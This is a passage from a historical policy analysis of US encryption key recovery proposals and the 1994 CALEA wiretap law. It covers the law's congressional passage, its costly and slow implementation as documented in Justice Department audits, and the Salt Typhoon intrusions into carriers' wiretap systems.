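Abelson and colleagues took no position on any bill or product, but they also asked what it would take to build a worldwide system that met the government's requirements. They estimated that by 2000 such a system might have to handle thousands of encryption products, thousands of recovery agents, 100 million internet users and hundreds of billions of keys. The United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might ask for a key.

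For every request, the agent would have to confirm the officer's identity, check the court order, match it to the right user and data, recover the key, and send it securely to the right people. The agent would have only two hours to do this, which might leave no time to resolve doubts. An impostor who stole an officer's electronic signature could use it to request other people's keys.

The stored keys would also attract thieves. In the simplest designs, the agent had a single private key that could unlock every file or message in its care. Anyone who stole it could read them all, and Abelson and colleagues noted that several commercial products worked almost exactly this way. Splitting keys between two agents reduced the danger but at least doubled the agents' costs. Abelson and colleagues thought even expert designers would make mistakes, since researchers had already found several faults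 in Clipper, which the NSA had designed.

They put the total cost at "potentially many billions of dollars" but did not show how they reached this figure, and they acknowledged that nobody had yet produced a workable economic model of key recovery. The figure is best read as an informed guess. Their argument about concentrated risk is stronger, because it follows from the requirement that someone other than the user always be able to decrypt the data quickly.

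Stephen Walker, the president of TIS, replied that the critics would be right only in the worst case, where the government made key recovery depend on a much larger system for managing everyone's keys. He argued that keeping the two separate would sharply reduce the costs and risks. Abelson and colleagues agreed with him that linking key recovery to the system for certifying users' identities made no technical sense. Walker sold key recovery products, but his argument was reasonable for companies that kept spare keys to their own files. It did not resolve the objections to secret access within two hours, which the export rules required even when companies held their own keys.

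Supporters of the policy also argued that few people were yet using strong encryption without key recovery, and that recoverable products could replace existing ones. Nobody built a system large enough to test this prediction or the critics' warnings.

### Why Congress did not impose a mandate

In early 1997 Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced a bill, H.R. 695, to relax export controls and forbid the government from making key recovery compulsory. Microsoft and Netscape lobbied for it. But on 3 September the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that all encryption products made in or imported into the United States should have key recovery built in. He said Congress could decide later how it would be switched on. He also wanted internet service providers to be able to decrypt communications immediately. Freeh described this as preserving the FBI's existing abilities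 and said he was not asking for new authority.

Between May and September 1997, five House committees produced five different versions of Goodlatte's bill, as Nunno describes. Two of the committees had finished before Freeh testified.

| Committee | Date reported (1997) | Main decision |
|---|---|---|
| Judiciary | 22 May | Kept the ban on compulsory key recovery, with minor changes |
| International Relations | 25 July | Widened the export relaxation; rejected, by 22 votes to 13, a power for the President to deny licences on national security grounds |
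| National Security | 12 September | Voted 45 to 1 to let the President set the maximum strength of exports |
| Intelligence | 16 September | Required products made or imported for American use after 31 January 2000 to give immediate access to readable data |
| Commerce | 29 September | Rejected the Oxley-Manton amendment for domestic restrictions by 35 votes to 16; adopted the Markey-White amendment by 40 to 11 |

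The Intelligence Committee's version came closest to making key recovery compulsory. It would have applied to manufacturers and importers, and people could have kept using products they already had. The Oxley-Manton amendment would have added a similar requirement to the Commerce Committee's version. The committee chose instead to create a centre to help the police keep up with encryption, and to order a study of what compulsory key recovery would involve. Its version also barred the government from making key escrow a condition of licensing any encryption product.

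Freeh had little support from the administration. The day after he testified, William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told the House Commerce Committee that Freeh had spoken only for the FBI. Gore also denied that the policy had changed. But an administration draft of a bill along the lines of Freeh's testimony was already circulating, and Gore's spokeswoman later described it as "technical assistance" that Congress had requested.

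The administration preferred S. 909, a Senate bill sponsored by John McCain, Bob Kerrey and Ernest Hollings. It left private users free to choose their encryption, but required key recovery in encryption that the government bought for secure networks or paid for with federal money. The Senate Commerce Committee voted 12 to 8 against replacing it with a more liberal bill, and approved S. 909 in June 1997. The committee never filed its report, and the bill went no further.

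Opposition became better organised in March 1998, when more than 100 companies and organisations formed a lobby called Americans for Computer Privacy. Its members included Microsoft, Netscape, Intel and Sun. The Los Angeles Times' *Ban on Computer Encryption Resisted* also lists telephone companies and the National Association of Manufacturers. The National Rifle Association, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Tax Reform gave the group support from across the political spectrum. Intel and Sun also belonged to the Key Recovery Alliance, which had always opposed government mandates. They could therefore offer key recovery to customers who wanted it while fighting a law that would force it on everyone else.

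This lobby formed after the 1997 votes, so it could not have influenced them. But software companies had lobbied hard before the votes. In March 1997, Bill Gates and 11 other technology executives went to Washington to ask Congress and the White House to abandon the administration's encryption policy.

The full House never voted on a mandate because the Rules Committee, which had to choose which of the five versions would go forward, took no action. The same deadlock stopped Goodlatte's attempt to relax export controls, so the industry did not clearly win either. But Freeh needed Congress to pass a new law, while his opponents only had to block one to keep domestic encryption unrestricted.

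### How the incentive disappeared

Permission to export 56-bit products, the reward for promising key recovery, soon lost much of its value. In 1997 volunteers used thousands of computers to break a 56-bit DES message in five months. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Companies that had wanted the permission now argued that foreign customers needed stronger encryption.

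Foreign competitors could increasingly supply encryption. A TIS survey in September 1997 found 653 foreign encryption products, 275 of which used DES. A later George Washington University study, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, found more than 800 by June 1999, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. These are counts of products, not sales, and officials maintained in 1997 that few people abroad were using them. The export rules in any case excluded encryption from the usual procedure for relaxing controls when foreign companies sold comparable products.

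American companies also found ways around the export controls. In March 1998 Network Associates announced that a Swiss company had developed a version of PGP from a printed book of specifications. The rules did not cover printed books, so Network Associates believed it had broken no law.

The administration then withdrew the export condition in stages. In July 1998 it announced that banks and other financial institutions in 45 countries would be able to buy strong American encryption without key recovery. In September it announced that companies would be able to export 56-bit products without key recovery to almost all customers after a single review. Under the original offer, new sales of this kind would have had to stop at the end of that year. In December the Bureau of Export Administration issued a rule that abolished the commitment plans and six-monthly reviews, and no longer required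 exporters of recoverable products to name a recovery agent.

The administration thus removed the deadline before anyone could see how many companies would keep their promises. The relaxation announced in September cannot have caused the weak demand for key recovery, because Daley had admitted failure five months earlier. But it did remove the main reason for companies to build key recovery for customers who had not asked for it.

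Companies still had a smaller incentive to build key recovery for another year, because many exports with keys longer than 56 bits needed it. In 1999 Goodlatte reintroduced his bill, which attracted 257 co-sponsors, more than half the House. Congress passed neither his bill nor another that proposed tax incentives for companies that developed key recovery products. In September 1999 the administration announced that companies could export encryption with keys of any length without key recovery, with some exceptions, and the Commerce Department issued the rules in January 2000. President Clinton also asked Congress for $80 million over four years for an FBI centre that would help investigators deal with encrypted evidence.

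## How did CALEA pass in 1994?

No member of Congress would sponsor the broad wiretap bill that the FBI proposed in 1992. CALEA, which passed two years later, covered far fewer companies and offered public money.

### Why the 1992 proposal failed

The Justice Department was already circulating a draft in March 1992. *The Digital Telephony Proposal* (1992), the hacker magazine Phrack's reprint of an Associated Press story, describes a plan to make telephone companies install wiretapping technology. Under the plan, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), their national regulator, could let them raise rates to help pay for it.

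The harsher version that followed in May contained nothing about rates or reimbursement, and it moved the power to set standards from the FCC to the Attorney General, as Banisar noted in *May '92 Version of FBI Digital Telephony Proposal* (1992). The Attorney General could also exempt whole classes of operators (the FBI's example was hospital telephone systems) or waive the rules for any company that asked.

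Leahy placed a coalition's analysis of the bill in the Congressional Record. Its 35 signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), AT&T, IBM, Microsoft and the main telephone trade association. They warned that the bill could reach office switchboards, company e-mail, banks' private networks and hobbyists' computer bulletin boards. The bill required access at every point on a message's route, although police need only one. The signatories also feared that criminals would discover the built-in access and that foreign customers would refuse equipment the American government could easily open.

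They did not object to wiretapping itself. They agreed that the FBI was entitled to companies' full cooperation but thought it was too soon to tell whether a new law was needed. This position left the telephone companies free to accept a different bill later.

The bill's breadth probably hurt it most. According to the House Judiciary Committee, police had always served most of their surveillance orders on the public telephone network, so the FBI had little immediate need to cover anyone else. Its attempt to do so gave computer companies a reason to join the telephone companies in opposing the bill. In late September 1992, Leahy told the Senate there was no time to settle the matter in that session.

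### What the telephone companies already owed the government

Until 1984, AT&T set the standards for the national telephone system and built or approved its equipment, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age* (1995) explains. The break-up of the Bell system left local service mainly to seven regional companies, which still ran most of the country's local lines in 1994. The rest of the industry was much more fragmented and included long-distance companies, cellular companies, and companies with fewer than 100 subscribers. A law for carriers therefore applied to many companies, but a few of them served most customers.

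Few companies made the switches that connected calls. When the FBI later paid for interception software, five manufacturers (Lucent, Nortel, Motorola, Siemens and AG Communications) received nearly all of the first $400 million, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. Lucent was AT&T's equipment business until 1996. The payments show how a small number of suppliers could serve many carriers, though they do not measure market share. Once a manufacturer had written the software for a type of switch, every carrier with that switch could use it.

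Federal and state regulators supervised what telephone companies charged, and the companies had long had a duty to help with wiretaps. In 1977 the Supreme Court read the wiretap law as requiring courts to order "any assistance necessary" when the government asked for it, and the government had to repay the companies' reasonable expenses. Police normally leased a line from the company's switch to their own listening post. CALEA newly required companies to design their networks so that they could still provide this help.

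Competition discouraged carriers from adding wiretap features voluntarily, because a carrier that paid for them could be at a disadvantage against a rival that did not. The FBI had promised in 1992 that a law would keep competition fair. By March 1994 the regional companies were meeting the FBI regularly in a joint committee, which had set up teams for cellular service and other problem areas. The committee's chairman, a telephone company executive, wrote that it now recognised the problems and could start to develop solutions. But companies could stay away or ignore the joint committee's recommendations, and the House Judiciary Committee concluded that a law was necessary.

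The carriers also wanted other things from Congress. GAO (1994) noted in September that Congress had been considering a major telecommunications law, and that existing laws and court orders restricted some kinds of competition. The carriers' other interests may have made them more willing to compromise over wiretaps, though that is only an inference from the timing.

### From the first hearing to the final vote

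The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, opened the campaign at a joint House and Senate hearing on 18 March 1994, before there was a bill. He cited an informal survey that found 91 cases in which technology had obstructed a wiretap or a similar order. Some people still doubted there was a problem, so the FBI went back to police agencies and produced the list of 183 cases in April.

On 9 August Representative Don Edwards and Senator Leahy, who chaired the two subcommittees that had held the hearing, introduced a new bill. Leahy had published the coalition's attack on the earlier proposal. The House version, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 4922* (1994), also had a Republican sponsor, Henry Hyde.

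Two days later the subcommittees held a second hearing. GAO's testimony, *Electronic Surveillance* (1994), gave the FBI qualified support. Police could still carry out most wiretaps, but they reported that technical problems had delayed some investigations and led them not to pursue some court orders. GAO thought the FBI had now reasonably defined the capabilities it wanted networks to have, but had not worked out how many simultaneous wiretaps it needed. GAO could not estimate the total cost. At the same hearing, Roy Neel, the president of the telephone trade association, made the industry's concession about new services.

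The new bill was much narrower than the FBI's. It exempted information services, office switchboards, and private networks such as those for cash machines. The House Judiciary Committee classed Lotus Notes, Microsoft Mail and Prodigy as information services. Lotus, Microsoft and Prodigy had all signed the coalition's paper in 1992, so the exemption removed much of their reason to fight the bill.

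The main remaining dispute was whether industry or the government should pay future costs. EFF's *House Telecommunications Subcommittee Considers Digital Telephony Proposal* (1994) describes a hearing on 13 September that dealt mostly with this question. Edwards and Representative Rick Boucher then negotiated a compromise with the industry, EFF and congressional staff. They reported that the FBI and the telephone trade association had also accepted it in principle.

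The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 29 September. Congress passed it on 7 October (McCandlish, *EFF Statement on and Analysis of Digital Telephony Act*, 1994), only two months after its introduction.

### The terms of the bargain

The table compares the final Act with what the FBI had wanted.

| | FBI proposal, May 1992 | CALEA, October 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Nearly all communications providers and operators of private switchboards | Carriers |
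| Time to comply | 18 months for the public network, three years for others | Four years, with possible extensions of up to two years |
| Who paid | Not stated | The government for older equipment; usually the carrier for newer equipment |
| Who set technical standards | The Attorney General | Industry bodies, subject to review by the FCC |
| Services that police could not tap | Not allowed | Allowed if compliance was not reasonably achievable |
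| Penalty | $10,000 a day for wilful violations | Up to $10,000 a day after a court order |

**Existing equipment.** Section 109 allowed the Attorney General to pay carriers for modifying equipment installed by 1 January 1995, and Congress authorised $500 million for this. If a carrier asked for payment and did not get it, the law treated its old equipment as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially changed it.

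Federal reimbursement spared carriers from rebuilding old switches at their own expense. The FBI got a budget for the switches that mattered most to it and could wait for carriers to replace the others. Civil liberties groups got some public control over the programme, because Congress had to appropriate the money and the Attorney General had to publish what each carrier received.

The $500 million was expensive for the number of wiretaps, at about $584,000 for each of the 856 wiretaps on the content of calls that courts had authorised in 1991, but it came to only about $3.60 for each of the country's 138 million telephone lines.

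Carriers generally had to pay for compliance in equipment they installed after 1 January 1995. Edwards and Boucher argued that designing wiretap access into a new switch was much cheaper than adding it later. This rule was the FBI's largest gain, since carriers would have to keep new technology open to wiretaps without new funding from Congress each time.

A carrier could ask the FCC to rule that compliance was not "reasonably achievable" because it was too expensive or too complex. If the FCC agreed, the carrier could ask the government to pay the cost. The House Judiciary Committee wanted this test to excuse companies when the expense was wholly out of proportion to the benefit. Edwards and Boucher wanted the FCC to use public proceedings to guard against unnecessary police demands and against companies trying to have the government pay for ordinary upgrades.

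Carriers could also ask the FCC to adjust their charges to recover reasonable costs. Police officials expected the effect on an average telephone bill to be insignificant, but the Office of Technology Assessment still regarded the costs as unknown in July 1995, after the carriers had accepted a lasting obligation.

Under section 107, a carrier that followed a published industry standard counted as complying with the Act, a protection known as a safe harbour. A carrier could also use another technical solution, or introduce a new service before a standard existed, as long as it met the Act's general requirements.

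The industry could therefore write the first interpretation of its own duties. The FBI had a right to be consulted, and anyone who found a standard deficient, including the FBI or a privacy group, could ask the FCC to set a different one. The FCC's standard had to protect the privacy of communications that the police had no authority to intercept. The House Judiciary Committee said the requirements were "both a floor and a ceiling", because Freeh had testified that he wanted no more access than police had in the past.

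Giving the industry this role was a real concession. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) records the FBI's complaint that the industry could decide what police needed. The FBI would have preferred that companies explain why a feature was technically impossible, instead of the FBI having to justify each feature.

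The maximum fine for noncompliance was still $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, but it had become harder to impose. A court first had to find that police had no reasonable alternative, such as another carrier, and that compliance was reasonably achievable or would have been if the company had acted in time. The court then had to issue an order giving the company a reasonable period to comply. A fine could start only after that order, and the court had to consider the company's good faith and ability to pay.

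The FBI kept a way to force a stubborn carrier or manufacturer to act, but companies that made an honest effort faced little risk. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill's fines to bring in less than $500,000 a year, or fewer than 50 days of fines at the maximum rate.

**Capacity.** The Act had separate rules for how many wiretaps a carrier had to support at once. The Attorney General had to publish estimates of how many the police would need in each area, and the government had to pay for any expansion. A carrier counted as compliant until the government agreed to pay. A shortage of cellular capacity was the largest category in the FBI's list of obstructed wiretaps, and the carriers had accepted a duty to fix it only at the government's expense.

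### Why civil liberties groups disagreed

EFF and the ACLU had opposed the FBI together in 1992. In 1994 EFF helped shape the bill, while the ACLU and EPIC, a privacy group, opposed it.

EFF had practical reasons to negotiate. The two subcommittee chairmen were sponsoring the bill, and the telephone companies, EFF's most powerful allies in 1992, were now mainly arguing about costs. Civil liberties groups alone would probably not have stopped it. By negotiating, they could help keep the internet out of the bill and obtain privacy protections they had wanted anyway.

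Some of these protections went beyond telephone wiretaps. Investigators had been able to get records of whom a person e-mailed by issuing their own subpoena. Under the bill, they would need a court order and would have to give specific reasons to believe that the records were relevant to a criminal investigation. Police could no longer use an order for dialled numbers to track a mobile phone's location. The bill also extended the wiretap law's privacy protection to cordless phones. McCandlish (1994), in *EFF Summary of the Edwards/Leahy Digital Telephony Bill*, pointed out that the processes for setting technical standards and capacity would also be open. Under the 1992 proposal, the Attorney General alone would have controlled the standards.

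Opponents could still object that none of this changed the bill's basic principle. Earlier law had required companies to help with wiretaps on whatever networks they chose to build. The coalition had argued in 1992 that a power to dictate how networks worked would be "a giant step beyond current law", and this objection still applied even though the bill covered only carriers. Built-in access could also create security risks for every customer, although police tapped very few lines.

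Opponents could also argue that one mandate would lead to another. EFF itself had warned that once telephone companies had paid to build in wiretapping, the FBI could ask Congress to restrict encryption so that the investment would not go to waste. The House Judiciary Committee tried to answer this fear by writing that the bill protected the right to use encryption, did not deal with Clipper, and was not meant to lead to a ban. The warning was partly right. In 1997 Freeh asked for key recovery in all encryption products, but Congress did not pass the law he wanted.

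## What did CALEA achieve, and at what cost?

CALEA gave police access to most mobile networks, where they came to do almost nine-tenths of their wiretapping. It achieved much less on landlines. By 2006 the government had spent about $450 million, and neither the FBI nor the FCC knew how many switches complied. Congress ordered the Justice Department's Inspector General to audit the programme every two years, and the reports from 1998 to 2008 are the best record of how the mandate worked.

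### Why carriers had modified nothing by 1998

When the Inspector General first reported, in March 1998, carriers had not modified any equipment and the FBI had not paid them anything, because the two sides could not agree on what a compliant switch had to do. Lack of money was not the obstacle, since the FBI's compliance fund had received about $102.6 million in the 1997 fiscal year.

The government published its own list of surveillance capabilities in June 1996, but CALEA let the industry write the standard. The industry's interim version, the J-Standard, came out only in December 1997, less than 11 months before carriers had to comply. The J-Standard left out nine capabilities that police considered necessary, which became known as the "punch list". In March 1998 the Justice Department asked the FCC to declare the standard deficient. The table shows what happened to each item during the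 dispute, according to a 2004 audit by the department's Office of the Inspector General.

| What police wanted | FCC, August 1999 | Appeals court, August 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| The speech of everyone on a conference call that the suspect sets up, including people on hold | Required | Not sent back |
| The identity of the active parties on a multiparty call | Required | Sent back to the FCC |
| Every dialling and signalling key that the suspect presses | Required | Sent back to the FCC |
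| Notice of network signals, such as ringing or a busy tone | Required | Sent back to the FCC |
| Timing information to match dialled numbers with recorded speech | Required | Not sent back |
| Digits that the suspect dials after another carrier has connected the call | Required | Sent back to the FCC |
| A message confirming that the tap still works | Not required | – |
| A tone that warns police if the line delivering the call fails | Not required | – |
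| Notice when the suspect changes the features on the line | Not required | – |

These details mattered to investigations. Someone using a calling card, for example, first dials the card company's number and then the number of the person they want to reach. Without the second number, police would know only that the suspect had called the card company. But the four general duties in section 103 did not settle whether police were entitled to such information.

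The industry challenged the FCC's order, and the federal appeals court in Washington sent four items back for further proceedings. According to the 2004 audit, the court also found that CALEA required every item. The Inspector General left that finding out of the 2006 audit, and it is hard to reconcile with the court's decision to send four items back. In April 2002 the FCC again required all six and told carriers to provide them by 30 June. Carriers therefore waited seven and a half years after CALEA became law for a settled list. One carrier told the auditors that developing the software generally took 18 to 24 months.

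The Act made the government pay for equipment "installed or deployed" by 1 January 1995. Industry representatives also challenged the FBI's definition of that phrase in court in April 1998, and the government won in August 2000.

The FBI fared no better with standards for newer technology. It had a single vote in the industry's standards groups. In February 2003 it stopped participating actively in a group writing a wireless broadband standard, because the other members had repeatedly rejected its contributions. The FBI considered the resulting standard deficient, but some carriers adopted it because no other official standard existed. One carrier's representatives thought the FBI would have made faster progress by securing the basic requirements first and adding others later. The FBI replied that police needs were well known and changed only when companies offered new services. Both complaints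 were reasonable, and both resulted from the 1994 bargain, which let the industry write the standards and allowed the FBI only to appeal them.

### How the deadline moved from 1998 to 2006

In September 1998 the FCC postponed the October deadline to June 2000, because no available technology would let carriers meet even the industry's own standard. From 2000 the FBI ran a programme called flexible deployment, which made further delay easier to obtain:

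1. A carrier gave the FBI a timetable for activating wiretap software on its switches, along with information about recent surveillance on them.
2. The FBI checked that the timetable did not delay the switches that mattered most to police.
3. If it was satisfied, the FBI supported the carrier's request to the FCC for up to two more years.
4. Under a notice that the FCC issued in 2001, the carrier received a preliminary extension as soon as it filed the request.

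In the first round, about 1,400 carriers applied for extensions to June 2002, covering 10,784 switches. In 2002, carriers filed another 607 applications for extensions to June 2004, covering 7,317 switches. In 2004, about 400 carriers sought extensions to June 2006 for 1,287 switches. The decline suggests progress, though some carriers in the last round may not have taken part in the first.

The FBI later complained that these extensions were delaying the law's implementation. The complaint had some merit for particular companies, but the FBI had proposed the programme and had supported the requests until shortly before then. In April 2003 it refused to support extensions for Verizon, BellSouth and SBC, three of the largest landline companies, saying they would not accommodate urgent police needs. When the auditors asked for evidence, the FBI referred them to the minutes of a police technical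 forum, which contained no significant mention of the problem. FBI staff then said that police had raised it at the meetings but nobody had written it down.

By 2006 the government had never brought an enforcement case under CALEA. The FBI told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that it had nothing to enforce, because the FCC had given carriers extensions for newer equipment and the Act treated older equipment as compliant until the government offered to pay. An industry representative said the Justice Department had never found a violation it could prove, but the absence of cases proves little when so many carriers had permission to wait. State and local police gave more practical reasons for not pursuing cases. They did not spend money on getting a court order if they knew the carrier could not perform the tap, and a hearing on non-compliance could take three months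 to arrange.

### Buying the software from a few manufacturers

The FBI could have repaid each carrier separately for wiretap software. It decided instead to buy the software for the whole country from the companies that made the switches, expecting a volume discount. The arrangement worked like this:

1. A manufacturer developed wiretap software for particular models of its switches.
2. The FBI paid the manufacturer for a "right-to-use" licence that covered every carrier with those switches.
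3. Each carrier received the software at no charge.
4. The carrier installed and activated it, trained its staff and set up its security procedures. The licence did not cover these costs.

CALEA originally allowed the FBI to reimburse only carriers, so some carriers signed the agreements too, and the FBI paid the manufacturers on the carriers' behalf. The first deal was with Nortel. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how the sums grew between the 2002 and 2004 audits.

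| Manufacturer | Paid or promised by March 2002 | Paid or promised by November 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Lucent | 170 | 189 |
| Nortel | 102 | 113 |
| Siemens | 40 | 60 |
| Motorola | 55 | 55 |
| AG Communications | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 397 | 447 |

Most of the increase paid for "dial-out" software, which sends intercepted calls to the police over ordinary telephone lines, so they do not have to wait for a carrier to set up extra lines.

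Carriers could use the licences on equipment of any age, including newer equipment they were generally supposed to pay for themselves. The public subsidy therefore went further than the text of the Act suggests, covering some costs that Congress had expected the industry to bear. This probably made carriers less resistant.

The auditors could not tell whether the price was fair. The FBI paid about 39 per cent less than the $734 million manufacturers had first asked for. But the manufacturers repeatedly refused to disclose their development costs, and in June 1999 the FBI wrote a formal justification for buying the software without that information. Its lawyers argued that a single purchase would limit the profit manufacturers could make from carriers, who would then have claimed the money back from the government. This may be right, but a discount from a seller's opening price is poor evidence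 of value, especially when the buyer has no competing offer. The Inspector General declined to give an opinion on the cost in both 2000 and 2008.

Estimates of the total cost were just as uncertain. Before CALEA passed, the industry expected to spend $3 billion to $5 billion, while the FBI's director expected $500 million to $1 billion. In 1998 and 1999, the industry's estimates were down to $1.3 billion. In December 2003, the FBI wanted another $204 million, partly for new capabilities such as locating mobile phones. The auditors doubted that anyone could calculate the final cost. No total exists for what carriers spent themselves, but one carrier told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that it had spent about $40 million on its own network.

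### Software that carriers had not activated

In 2002 the FBI still had no agreement with any carrier to pay for activating the software, which was necessary for a compliant tap. The 2004 audit contains the most detailed count of where the software was. In the table, older switches date from before 1995 and newer ones from after 1995, and the last column gives the FBI's best estimate of how much of the software had been activated.

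| Type of switch | Total | Had the software | Share | Estimated activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older landline | 11,742 | 4,619 | 39% | 10–20% |
| Newer landline | 2,935 | 1,508 | 51% | 10–20% |
| Older mobile | 317 | 270 | 85% | 50% |
| Newer mobile | 1,799 | 1,530 | 85% | 90% |

The last column is ambiguous because the auditors apply the FBI's estimates to all switches in one passage, and only to switches that already had the software in another. If 10 to 20 per cent refers to all 14,677 landline switches, carriers had activated the software on about 1,500 to 2,900 of them. If it refers only to the 6,127 with the software, the number is about 600 to 1,200, or between 4 and 8 per cent of all landline switches. The FBI had not collected exact figures for either mobile or landline switches.

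The government and the carriers disagreed about the price of activating CALEA features on older landline switches. GTE, SBC and Verizon submitted proposals that together exceeded the $500 million Congress had authorised, and the FBI considered them exorbitant. The one early exception was Salt Lake City, where the FBI agreed to pay Qwest $6.2 million to prepare its network for the 2002 Winter Olympics.

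In two more agreements in 2005, Verizon accepted $2.9 million and BellSouth $1.6 million, according to the 2008 audit by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. The 2006 audit gives the same sums without naming the companies and puts the total number of switches at 1,825, or about $2,500 per switch. At that rate, activating the software on all 11,742 older landline switches would have cost about $29 million. This estimate is rough because other companies had different equipment and many of their switches did not yet have the software. A fourth company had opened its negotiations by asking for $170 million, so the eventual price was far below what some carriers had wanted.

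The agreements came too late to start a wider programme. In 2007 Congress took back $40.3 million of the unspent money. The final accounts, in a 2008 summary by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, show that $451.7 million, more than 98 per cent of the money spent, went on software licences. Another $7.5 million went on deployment, activation and testing, and $5,037 was left.

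### Why nobody knew how many carriers complied

In 2006 the Inspector General reported the same activation estimates as two years earlier and explained why they were unreliable. The FBI had inferred much of its information from carriers' requests for more time to comply. Because 1,400 carriers had applied in 2000 and only about 400 in 2004, the FBI concluded that the other 1,000 were now compliant. It also assumed that landline switches that had never been in the programme, perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the total, were compliant.

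CALEA did not require carriers to show that they had complied. The FCC told the auditors that it could not tell whether a carrier that had not asked for an extension had complied or was gambling that police would never send it a wiretap order. The FCC did not even have a complete list of carriers, because states licensed them and did not always keep their records up to date.

Carriers gave a more favourable account of their compliance. Five landline companies told the auditors that all 1,285 of their newer switches and 1,624 of their 4,135 older ones complied, or 54 per cent overall. Three mobile companies reported that all 872 of their switches complied. These figures are self-reported and cover only eight companies. But they fit the incentives in the law, since several landline carriers were waiting for the FBI's money before activating the software on older equipment.

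A voluntary survey that the FBI sent out in late 2005 found a different kind of failure, in which carriers had the software running but still could not provide a compliant wiretap. The 258 carriers that replied reported on 3,858 switches, of which 1,530, or nearly 40 per cent, could not produce one. On 169 of these the carrier had not installed the software, and on another 151 it had not activated it. On the remaining 1,210, almost four-fifths of the failures, the expensive part of the work was complete and the software was running, but the carrier had not trained its staff to use it or had not otherwise made it available to police.

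The Justice Department asked the FCC to make carriers report their progress by fixed dates. The FCC refused, but it required certain providers to state on a new form how far they complied.

### What police gained

Where the features worked, police officials valued them. Before CALEA, a carrier's employee and a police officer both had to be at the switch during a tap. Afterwards, the carrier could set up any tap on its network from one central office, which saved both sides travel and time.

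The new taps cost more, however. Police paid carriers about $250 for a traditional wiretap and about $2,200 for one with CALEA features, although the carriers now did less work. Some agencies could not afford as many CALEA taps as they wanted and ordered traditional ones instead. Police also had to buy and maintain equipment to receive the calls, and one agency was paying carriers about $20,000 a month just for the dedicated lines that delivered them. CALEA specified what information carriers had to provide but did not prescribe a single way to deliver it, so police sometimes had to buy different equipment for different carriers.

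The poor results on landlines did less damage than it might appear, because suspects had moved to mobile phones. In 2004, 88 per cent of authorised wiretaps were for portable devices, compared with 5 per cent for homes and 2 per cent for businesses. One landline company said that fewer than 1 per cent of the orders it received from 2002 to 2004 called for CALEA features. When the auditors asked for examples of failed taps, the FBI produced 23, all involving mobile or internet calls. The carriers had since found a solution or hired an outside company to handle their CALEA duties.

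The way Congress had divided the costs also suited mobile networks. About 85 per cent of the mobile switches in the 2004 count were newer, compared with 20 per cent of the landline switches. The duty to comply applied fully to new equipment, so it took effect fastest among mobile carriers, which were still building their networks.

Courts authorised 1,058 wiretaps in 1995 and 1,359 in 2002, a rise of 28 per cent, while the average cost fell from $56,454 to $54,586. Police kept wiretapping despite slow compliance with CALEA, because the traditional method still worked on many lines. The totals do not measure how much CALEA helped, because they exclude intelligence wiretaps and agencies did not have to report taps they had given up on.

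### The extension to broadband and internet telephony

By 2005 telephone calls were moving to the internet. A research firm expected U.S. residential customers for internet telephony to grow from 3 million that year to 27 million by the end of 2009. CALEA allowed the FCC to extend the law to replacements for local telephone service. In response to the shift, the FCC used this power to cover companies that provided broadband over their own networks, and internet telephone companies whose customers could exchange calls with ordinary telephones.

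Opponents argued that Congress had exempted information services, and the FCC answered that CALEA defined a carrier more broadly than general communications law did. In June 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the extension by two votes to one in *American Council on Education v. FCC*. The FCC could therefore extend the mandate to new kinds of network without Congress amending the Act, though not to every communications service.

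### Chinese hackers and the wiretap systems

The coalition that fought the FBI's bill in 1992 had warned that criminals might find and use built-in access to telephone networks. In September 2024 the public learned that hackers working for the Chinese government had broken into American carriers, in a campaign that investigators call Salt Typhoon. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) reports that at least eight American communications companies were breached. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) puts the number at nine or more and reports that, over two years, the hackers also entered the companies' systems for handling wiretap requests.

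Officials have confirmed part of this. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, announced that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. The FBI (2025) repeated these findings the following April when it asked the public for tips.

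Such information could be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it might show which of its agents the United States was watching. But neither statement specifies which systems the hackers took it from. A Congressional Research Service report, as summarised by the law firm Alston & Bird, concluded only that the hackers "may have" entered the system that carriers use for court-approved access. In December 2024, officials told reporters that they thought the hackers had wanted wide access to Americans' information, not just to information about police investigations (Fortune, 2024).

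The theft does not prove that CALEA gave the hackers their way in. The FCC says they exploited publicly known software flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Federal News Network's *FCC to vote on reversing cyber rules adopted after Salt Typhoon hack* (2025) cites a CISA warning that the hackers had focused on the large routers that direct traffic through carriers' networks, and had often altered them to keep their access. They could have used such weaknesses even without CALEA, and carriers would still have held some records of court-ordered taps under the older law.

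CALEA probably made the damage worse once the hackers were inside. When an employee had to set up each tap at the switch, an intruder could not have found all of a carrier's taps in one place. The central, remote control that police welcomed in 2006 brought the taps together. Abelson and colleagues had warned of the same danger in key recovery. Salt Typhoon is the best evidence so far that the danger was also real for wiretapping, although the public record does not show how far the hackers got into the systems that carried out the taps.

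### Who has to secure the network

On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA already obliged carriers to protect their networks against hackers. It relied on section 105, which requires a carrier to ensure that any interception inside its switching premises is legally authorised and involves one of its employees. The FCC reasoned that carriers therefore had to prevent all other interception. It thought they were unlikely to do so without basic precautions, such as changing default passwords, fixing known software flaws and requiring more than a password to log in. The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed rules that would have required a much wider group of companies, including broadcasters and satellite operators, to write and maintain cybersecurity plans.

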